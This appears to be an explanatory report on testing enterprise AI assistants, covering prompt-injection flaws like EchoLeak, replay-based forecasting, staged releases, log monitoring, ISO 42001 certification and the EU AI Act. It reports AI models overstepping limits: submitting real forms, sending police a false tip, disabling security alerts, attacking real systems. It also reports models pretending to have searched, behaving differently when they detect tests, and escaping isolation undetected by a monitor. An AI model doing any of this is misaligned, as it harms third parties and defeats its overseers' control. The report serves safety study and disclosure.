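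Permissions can cause a leak without any attacker, as with the salary spreadsheet that someone had shared with the whole company. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that training a model not to repeat its training data doesn't prevent such leaks, so they recommend testing privacy across the whole application. A vendor can build a messy test account, with old folders shared too widely and two employees with the same name, but it has to guess how its customers' accounts are messy.

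Microsoft likewise considers assessments of individual models less effective for agents, whose risk depends on how people combine tools, grant permissions and chain actions. Individual cases show that the problem is real, but no published study seems to measure how much an assistant's failure rate varies from one customer to another.

### Long tasks and memory

Many safety tests send one request and judge one response. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute compared this kind of test with a longer task. They tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into programming software, running on four different models. They used 204 harmful requests with each model, which gave 816 responses in each condition.

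Direct requests produced 8 unsafe responses out of 816, or about 1%. Two other single-step versions of the test gave the same count. When the work was spread over a development task with many steps, all 816 responses were unsafe, and two experts confirmed each one.

The 816 responses all came from one scripted procedure, so they provide much less evidence than 816 independent results would. The study also doesn't show that every long task has this effect, and its user was the attacker, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. But a team relying on the single-step tests would have reported a 1% failure rate for an assistant that failed every time in a setting close to its normal use.

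Some faults appear only after time has passed. The programming assistant Claude Code had one from 26 March to 10 April 2026, according to thezvi's *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*, an issue of a newsletter about AI. The program was supposed to remove the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it keep removing reasoning after every later turn. An automated test that finishes in a few minutes would never have triggered the bug.

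When an assistant has memory, an attack may not cause harm until weeks later. For example, a stranger's email in January could get an assistant to remember a false bank account for a supplier, and the assistant could use that account when an employee asks it to prepare a payment in March. Test programs normally reset the environment between runs to keep results comparable, which also erases the false memory before it can do harm. Testers need a separate test that plants the email, ends the session, starts a new one and checks which account the assistant uses.

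### Changes after the test

Claude Code had two other faults that spring, both from deliberate changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make the assistant respond faster. Users disliked the results and blamed the model, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter. This made the assistant's code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. Anthropic has since promised larger internal tests before such changes reach everyone.

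These faults affected quality, not security, but an edit to a safety instruction, such as the system message that restrained Phi-4, could go wrong in the same way. A vendor that rents its model from another company may also receive changes it didn't make.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, found signs of this kind of drift in ChatGPT. The study measured how often several models misbehaved in real conversations. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within the lifetime of one release than between one release and the next, so a rate measured in the week of a launch may be wrong a month later. The study can't separate the causes, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods, and users' requests may have changed too.

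### Users who aren't testers

Many failures begin with a reasonable request from someone in a hurry, but testers tend to look for hostile requests. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, bases some of its tasks on ordinary working conditions such as urgency, shared passwords and convenient shortcuts. In one example, a developer needs disk space quickly, and the agent can delete a few specific files or take a broad, destructive shortcut. The developer has no bad intent, and no sentence in the request would trigger a filter.

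OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a case from the company's offices. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. A red teamer trying to disable the notifications would probably have asked for that directly, and the agent might well have refused.

Users' requests also change over time. An accounting assistant tested in summer will face different questions at the end of the tax year, and a new connector may lead people to try tasks that nobody tested.

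### Models that recognise a test

A test measures ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test, and many models now do suspect one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI tested only the model itself, and nobody has published a similar figure for a finished business assistant.

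A model that notices it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. Anthropic looked for cases in which it did, using tools that read the model's internal activations, and a judge scored the results. By this measure, awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how to correct the test results.

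OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones. These figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

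The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% when it thought the test was about resisting injected instructions. In the second case, it presumably mistook the warning for an attack and ignored it.

In a test of prompt injection, the same suspicion would raise the score instead, because ignoring the planted text is the right response. An assistant could then score well in the test and still obey a similar email in a real mailbox, where nothing has made it suspicious. Hsu and Arnesen didn't test this, and they matched test cases to real ones only approximately. But a vendor can't assume that recognizing a test always shifts scores in the same direction.

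OpenAI reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test could still help choose between two models even though it gave the wrong rate for both.

### The trade-off between realism and isolation

More realistic tests are harder for the assistant to recognise, but they can also do damage outside the test. An assistant with access to live email might send a confidential file to a stranger. Isolating the test prevents this, but misses any behaviour that depends on the outside world.

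Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

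On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported less serious cases from its own evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. One model submitted a real government form because its practice copy either failed to load or closed by accident. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

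Anthropic considers the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company has abandoned some public evaluations and moved others offline, and that it will keep the restriction until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

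The network has to enforce a model's isolation, because telling the model that it is isolated isn't enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in earlier incidents, models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection on. Models then attacked real systems, apparently believing that the systems were part of the exercise.

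But a staging environment that blocked all outside traffic would have hidden some of the flaws described earlier. EchoLeak sent data out through a live Teams service, and ForcedLeak used a domain whose registration had expired. Blocking would have stopped both requests before anyone saw where the data went. A reasonable compromise for an office assistant is to run the vendor's real services with invented customers and let data leave only for servers the testers own. The testers can then see whether a relay works without sending data to outsiders.

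### Replaying real conversations

Another compromise is to reuse past conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed account details and other identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then wrote the next response, and another model judged whether it contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The researchers used the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after launch. After launch, they applied the same judge to live conversations and compared the two rates.

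The study covers four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and about 1.3 million conversations, and is the fullest published comparison of pre-release scores with production rates. For disallowed content, OpenAI usually tested models with stored prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, much as a regression suite does. In 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, those prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 7 times, about what chance would give. Replayed conversations predicted it correctly 12 times.

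Forecasting the actual rate was harder. For the GPT-5.4 release, the replay method had a smaller error than the stored prompts in 6 of 9 categories. But it did better than assuming no change since the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It had an advantage mainly where the rate had changed a lot, with a smaller error in 8 of 11 such categories.

Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the live service would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since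 corrected what the researchers think was the main difference.

Replay largely solved the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to classify conversations as real or as tests, a model labelled 99–100% of the purpose-built tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The purpose-built tests were often recognisable from their exam-style questions or the names of the files requested. A mailbox that holds ten tidy emails, one of them suspicious, would probably be easy to recognise as a test too.

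Tools make replay much harder. If the new model searches a customer database differently from the old one, there is no stored result to return. Connecting it to the live database could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model invent plausible results, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. The simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

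A further model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it. This is a good result, since 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. However, code is a favourable case because engineers keep a complete history of it. Few companies could reconstruct an employee's mailbox, calendar and customer records exactly as they were at a given moment.

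The method has other limits for business assistants. The main study replaced only one response in each conversation, so it didn't test how a new model behaves over a long task. Replay can also miss rare failures, because it only finds what is in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Past conversations contain only attacks that people have already tried, if any, so replay can't replace a search for new ones.

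### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged release, a vendor gives a new version to a small group of customers and watches for problems before expanding it. This limits the damage from a fault and provides evidence from real mailboxes. But a rare failure may take a long time to show up. If p is the failure rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3 ÷ p requests, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs. The table shows how long that takes for a preview group that sends 5,000 requests a day.

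| Failure rate | Requests needed | Days, if monitoring catches every failure | Days, if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Less than 1 | About 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60 | 120 |

At the lowest of these rates, a two-week preview would have only about a 50% chance of including at least one failure. If the full service handled 10 million requests a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day after launch.

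Companies that volunteer for early features also probably have more technical staff and tidier permissions than average. More importantly, criminals have little reason to attack a feature that hardly anyone uses yet. A preview without incidents is therefore decent evidence about accidents but almost none about attacks, so the red team should attack the preview version through its own accounts while the preview runs.

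Vendors can also compare two versions on live traffic by randomly assigning some customers to each. Both versions need to run at the same time because, as the ChatGPT data suggest, failure rates drift even within a single release. If a team compares this week's new version with last month's old one, it can't separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the season.

Small rates require a lot of traffic. To notice a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 requests, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each version needs:

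n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 requests

A large vendor can collect that many in hours, but the maker of a specialised accounting assistant might need a year. For irreversible actions, a single confirmed case should stop the rollout anyway.

### Reading the logs

A vendor can log every tool call, including which tool the assistant used, what inputs it gave the tool, whose permissions it had, which sources it had read, and whether the user approved. Software can then search the logs for suspicious sequences. For a service-desk assistant, a useful rule would flag any task in which the assistant read a stranger's ticket and then changed a contact address that the employee hadn't mentioned. The rule works whatever the ticket said, but someone has to think of that harm first.

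Many companies now have a language model read the logs as well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, warns that such monitoring is becoming less reliable. In one experiment, the researchers had models try to escape an isolated environment while a monitor examined their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

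The 45% leaves out runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. If the refusal rate was the same in this environment, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs:

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

These were also deliberate attempts by a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. An assistant that obeys a hostile email usually isn't trying to hide from the vendor. But the result is a reason to examine the assistant's reasoning as well as its actions, and to keep simple rules for the most harmful actions.

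Logs are useful only if somebody reads them promptly. Haiku submitted its false police tip on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems, which the company also found by going back through old transcripts. It later reviewed 481 million transcripts, so searching at this scale is possible. For an assistant that can issue refunds, the search would have to run within minutes of the action to help the customer much.

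A working defence can hide the model's weaknesses in the logs, just as it can in tests. OpenAI notes this problem in its own monitoring. An attack that a filter repeatedly blocks is therefore worth replaying in a test environment with the filter off.

### Outside reports and switching a feature off

Bug bounties bring in outside researchers who test the live product and don't share its developers' assumptions. They can find a relay such as the one in Teams because their accounts run on the same servers as everyone else's. But they normally attack accounts they set up themselves, so they are unlikely to find a leak that depends on one customer's old sharing settings.

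Microsoft's Security Response Center processed more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, according to the company's report on responsible AI. Microsoft doesn't describe this as a count of AI reports, and the center also handles Windows and the rest of the company's software. The figure includes submissions whether or not they were confirmed as faults, so it reflects how much the center has to sort through but is little help in estimating how many faults Copilot has.

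That year Microsoft also formalised incident response playbooks for 13 topics, which involve several departments. A playbook sets out in advance who investigates, who contains the damage and who informs customers. EchoLeak suggests why such planning matters for AI faults, since part of the five-month repair was spent finding the right teams and explaining the flaw to them.

The quickest way to contain a fault is often to switch off the affected feature. Developers can put a feature behind a setting on the vendor's servers, so that staff can disable it for every customer without a new release. It helps if they can disable one part at a time. During an attack like EchoLeak, Microsoft could stop Copilot from displaying outside images and leave the rest of the product running. Microsoft also gives customers' administrators controls to block an agent or revoke its access.

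Staff should test these switches before they need them, because other features may depend on the part being turned off. Turning a feature off also doesn't undo what it has already done. If a hostile ticket changed 200 addresses, someone has to find and restore them, which is possible only if the log recorded the old values. False memories and hostile records also stay in the system, where they can affect the assistant again when the feature is turned back on.

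Before switching a withdrawn assistant back on, the vendor can replay the incident with new safeguards in place. OpenAI did this after withdrawing an internal model for taking actions its users didn't want. It reran a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Anthropic ran a similar check on its new tools for blocking unsafe web actions, and the tools stopped every case Anthropic had reported. Both checks used only known incidents.

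### What customer confidentiality hides

Most of these methods work best when the vendor can read what happened, but business customers have good reasons not to allow that, since their assistants handle contracts, salaries and medical notes. The ChatGPT study excluded the business version of the product, conversations through the API, conversations with attached files, and conversations from users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improvement. The best available evidence on predicting production failures therefore leaves out most of what makes an office assistant risky.

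Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because an email about the price of a merger can identify both companies without naming either. Logs are also a risk, because a stored conversation may contain the same data that a successful attack would steal. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs and telemetry (reports that software automatically sends to its maker) among the places where private data can leak.

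Outside researchers see even less. OpenAI says laboratories usually can't share real conversations with academics or safety organisations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small, but the comparison covered ordinary chats with ChatGPT. A similar collection from office assistants would contain companies' mail and customer records, which few companies would agree to publish.

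A vendor can still learn a good deal without reading any text. It can count how often an assistant updates a contact after reading an outside email, how often users reject a proposed action, and how often a filter fires. If contact updates at one company jump from 5 a day to 200, the vendor can ask the customer to investigate. But the count won't reveal a careful attacker who changes only one address.

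When a customer finds an attack, the vendor usually can't copy the hostile email and the surrounding correspondence into its shared test library. An engineer can instead write a fictional version with the same structure, in which a stranger's message arrives by the same route and tries to trigger the same tool. It is especially important to run this test on the version of the assistant that failed, because the detail that made the original attack succeed may have been in the part she had to leave out.

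## Can customers and regulators check that the testing was done?

Customers can usually find out that a vendor tests its assistant, but rarely what the testers attacked or how often the attacks worked. In most cases, no regulator has to check these details.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue hosted by MIT, is the best survey of what vendors disclose. It covers public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025. Thirteen were enterprise agents, which automate business tasks or let companies build agents that do. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, including guardrails, test results and known incidents. They found nothing in 69 of 104 cases (66%) for the enterprise agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

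### What seven vendors disclose

Three of the eight fields concern testing: which risks the vendor evaluated, what its own safety evaluations found, and whether outsiders tested the product. The AI Agent Index has "None found" in all three for six large or well-known vendors: SAP (*Joule Agents*), Salesforce (*Agentforce*), ServiceNow (*AI Agents*), Google (*Gemini Enterprise*), IBM (*watsonx Orchestrate*) and the workplace search company Glean (*Glean Agents*). The entry for a seventh, Microsoft (*Copilot Agents*), has information about testing.

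| Product | Testing fields with information (of 3) | Safety fields with information (of 8) | Compliance standards listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot agents | 3 | 5 | ISO/IEC 42001 and 27018 |
| Google Gemini Enterprise | 0 | 3 | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC, FedRAMP and others |
| ServiceNow AI Agents | 0 | 3 | A company-wide list |
| Glean Agents | 0 | 3 | ISO 27001, SOC 2 and others |
| SAP Joule agents | 0 | 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
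| Salesforce Agentforce | 0 | 2 | ISO 27001, SOC 2, FedRAMP High and others |
| IBM watsonx Orchestrate | 0 | 2 | None found |

Six of the seven entries list compliance standards, most of which cover general information security or privacy. Staufer and colleagues also found that enterprise platforms as a whole treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security. All seven vendors give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, but they mostly don't publish what their own testers found.

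"None found" means that the researchers found no public information. The vendor may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, or the researchers may have missed something, as they did in at least two entries. Agentforce's entry lists no known incidents, although Noma had published ForcedLeak three months before the cut-off date. Microsoft's entry lists no guardrails, although the company describes several. But the researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, so a vendor with published test results could easily have pointed to them. Only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments.

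This is common outside business software too. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four had their own system card, a document that describes a system's risks and how its developer tested for them. All four were coding, chat or computer-use agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Even Microsoft's entry contains no results. It records that the company worked with OpenAI to test Copilot at the model level, tested the finished application before release, and kept testing afterwards. Microsoft also pays outsiders for penetration tests, in which they try to break in. Its public page refers readers to a separate document portal for the findings.

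A mention of testing can tell a customer very little. Staufer and colleagues found that PacketLabs had done a penetration test on the Breeze agents from HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, but they found no published method or results. According to *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a risk assessment by the security company Adversa AI, that test confirmed that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. If so, a customer who knew only that an outside firm had tested the product would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about its security.

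### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and records that govern an organisation's use of AI. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026) lists the areas that certification covers, including governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and suppliers. An auditor might therefore check that a vendor has a procedure for handling reported vulnerabilities and follows it. The certificate doesn't show that anybody attacked the assistant, or that an attack would fail.

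A certified product can still have a known vulnerability. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced Copilot's certificate on 25 March 2025, when a vulnerability called EchoLeak could still have let a stranger's email make Copilot leak a company's data. Aim Security had reported EchoLeak in January, and Microsoft didn't finish fixing it until May.

This doesn't prove the auditors made a mistake, because a company can have a sound process for fixing vulnerabilities and still have one open. Neither Microsoft nor the auditors have said whether the audit covered EchoLeak. But the slow repair was partly a management problem, so it is fair to ask whether a management audit should have caught it.

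In March 2026 Copilot passed another audit with no non-conformities and no suggestions for improvement. Less than three months later, Microsoft patched the flaw behind SearchLeak, an attack that sent data out through Bing. Bing had been on Copilot's list of trusted domains since at least 2025, so part of the flaw was probably present during the audit.

Microsoft calls the 2026 audit a recertification, while Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes it as a surveillance audit. Under ISO schemes, a surveillance audit is normally a lighter yearly check between full audits, which take place every three years. Collab365, a site for people who use Microsoft's business software, also points out that the certificate doesn't cover a customer's own content, permissions or agents. For example, the certificate doesn't protect a customer whose staff have shared a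 salary spreadsheet with the whole company.

Customers should also check which products a certificate names. Microsoft's compliance page lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. ISOPlanner's *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide from a compliance-software company, adds Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents.

The certificate has some value because a vendor must keep records of which AI systems it runs, who approved them and why in order to obtain one, and an investigator would need those records after an incident. A buyer can reasonably treat the certificate as evidence of orderly management, but should ask separately for evidence about attacks.

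### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most important law here, and its explicit requirement for adversarial testing applies to makers of models. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models, which can be built into many kinds of product, have had to document them and explain their abilities and limits to the businesses that build on them. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them with attacks, document the tests and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand the documentation and evaluate a model itself, but the Act doesn't require makers to publish the results of their attacks.

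A vendor that builds an assistant on another company's model normally doesn't take on these duties. Testing the model also wouldn't reveal a fault such as a trusted domain that has expired.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to whole products, so they come closer to what a customer needs. A system can be high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to choose between job applicants or a bank uses it to judge whether people can repay a loan. The maker of a high-risk system must protect it against attempts to manipulate it and keep dated, signed test reports that the authorities can inspect. For most such uses, however, makers assess their own compliance. The rules also don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but ISOPlanner notes that companies now have sixteen extra months, which moves the date to December 2027.

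An ordinary assistant that summarises email and drafts replies falls into neither group. Its vendor has lighter duties, mainly to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. If a customer starts using the same assistant to rank job applicants, that use may be high-risk, and the customer can take on the legal duties of the assistant's maker. The customer would then need evidence that the assistant resists attacks hidden in CVs, and the vendor may be the only one who has it.

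The United States has a voluntary arrangement that also focuses on models. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 January 2027 they are also supposed to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a committee of each company's board should meet to review compliance.

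Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the controls cover models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They are also meant to stop models from unexpectedly accessing systems, which could matter for an office agent. But the announced milestones don't call for auditing finished business assistants or publishing the auditor's findings. Microsoft, SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow haven't signed the accord. Their customers may benefit indirectly, because nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

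### The charge of security theater

Certificates and current law give customers little evidence about attacks, so customers depend on what vendors choose to say. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) examined how companies and researchers use the term "red teaming". They found that the activities differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in their targets, the people and resources involved, and what happened to the findings. They argue that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

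Critics of companies' public claims about testing accept that the companies may test effectively in private. Their criticism applies well to business assistants. When Microsoft describes "extensive red team testing" of Copilot, a customer learns that testers attacked both the model and the application, but not how long they spent, whether they planted instructions in shared documents, or whether any finding delayed the release.

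Salesforce describes its process in more detail. If a model scores below a certain range on a safety measure, Salesforce feeds it deceptive inputs to find weaknesses. In a later announcement, the company promised to share more about its testing, including case studies. Knowing the process helps customers judge whether the method is sensible, but they also need to know how the product they are buying performed.

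Vendors can reply that publishing details of their testing helps attackers, which is a strong argument when the attacks still work. Staufer and colleagues considered a similar objection to their own work and decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk. But they used only information that was already public, so their answer doesn't settle whether a vendor should reveal what its own testers found.

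The objection that disclosure helps attackers is much weaker for the date of a test, the version tested or the number of attempts, because an attacker can't use them to work out what to write. An overall success rate reveals slightly more, because it suggests how well repeated attempts might work, but an attacker with a subscription can find that out by trying.

Vendors may withhold test results as much to avoid commercial embarrassment as to protect security. A vendor that publishes a 3% attack success rate may lose sales to a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the first vendor's product is safer. A common reporting requirement, set by a regulator or by large customers acting together, would reduce this disadvantage.

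### What vendors could publish safely

A useful disclosure could fit on one page. The figures below are invented, for a service-desk assistant that can change records and issue refunds.

| Item | Example | What it tells the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 8, with email connected and web search off | Whether the tested product resembles hers |
| Scope | 20 forbidden actions, with attacks sent by ticket, email and shared document; phone calls not tested | Which routes nobody tried |
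| Stored attacks | 300 different attacks, one run each, no successes | Whether known faults have returned |
| New attacks | 2 of 20 forbidden actions achieved, with up to 320 tries for each | How the assistant holds up against a persistent attacker |
| Scoring | A program checked the records, and people read every flagged answer | How far to trust the counts |
| Fix times | Median 21 days, longest 140 days | How long customers stay exposed after a report |

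The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. A vendor that reported only "10%" for the new attacks would hide that it had tried just 20 actions. With 2 successes in 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 30%. The vendor should report this result separately from the more reassuring one from the 300 stored attacks.

The vendor could withhold the wording of every attack. Until it had fixed the faults, it also wouldn't name the two actions testers got the assistant to perform. After that, a short description of what failed would help other companies test for the same weakness, as the published accounts of EchoLeak and SearchLeak do.

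These figures would still come from the vendor, which could make them look better by choosing weak attacks. An outside auditor could make this harder. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor could read the full list of attacks, choose some at random, watch them run against the version that customers have, and add a few new ones. The published page would include the auditor's name and whether the results matched the vendor's. Customers could run a smaller version of the exercise in a test account with their own settings, which the vendor can't fully reproduce.

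Fix times are easier to compare between vendors than success rates. They are also easier to check, at least for flaws that outsiders report, because the outsiders know when they reported the flaw and can test the fix. For flaws that a vendor's own staff find, the auditor would have to compare the dates in internal reports with release records.
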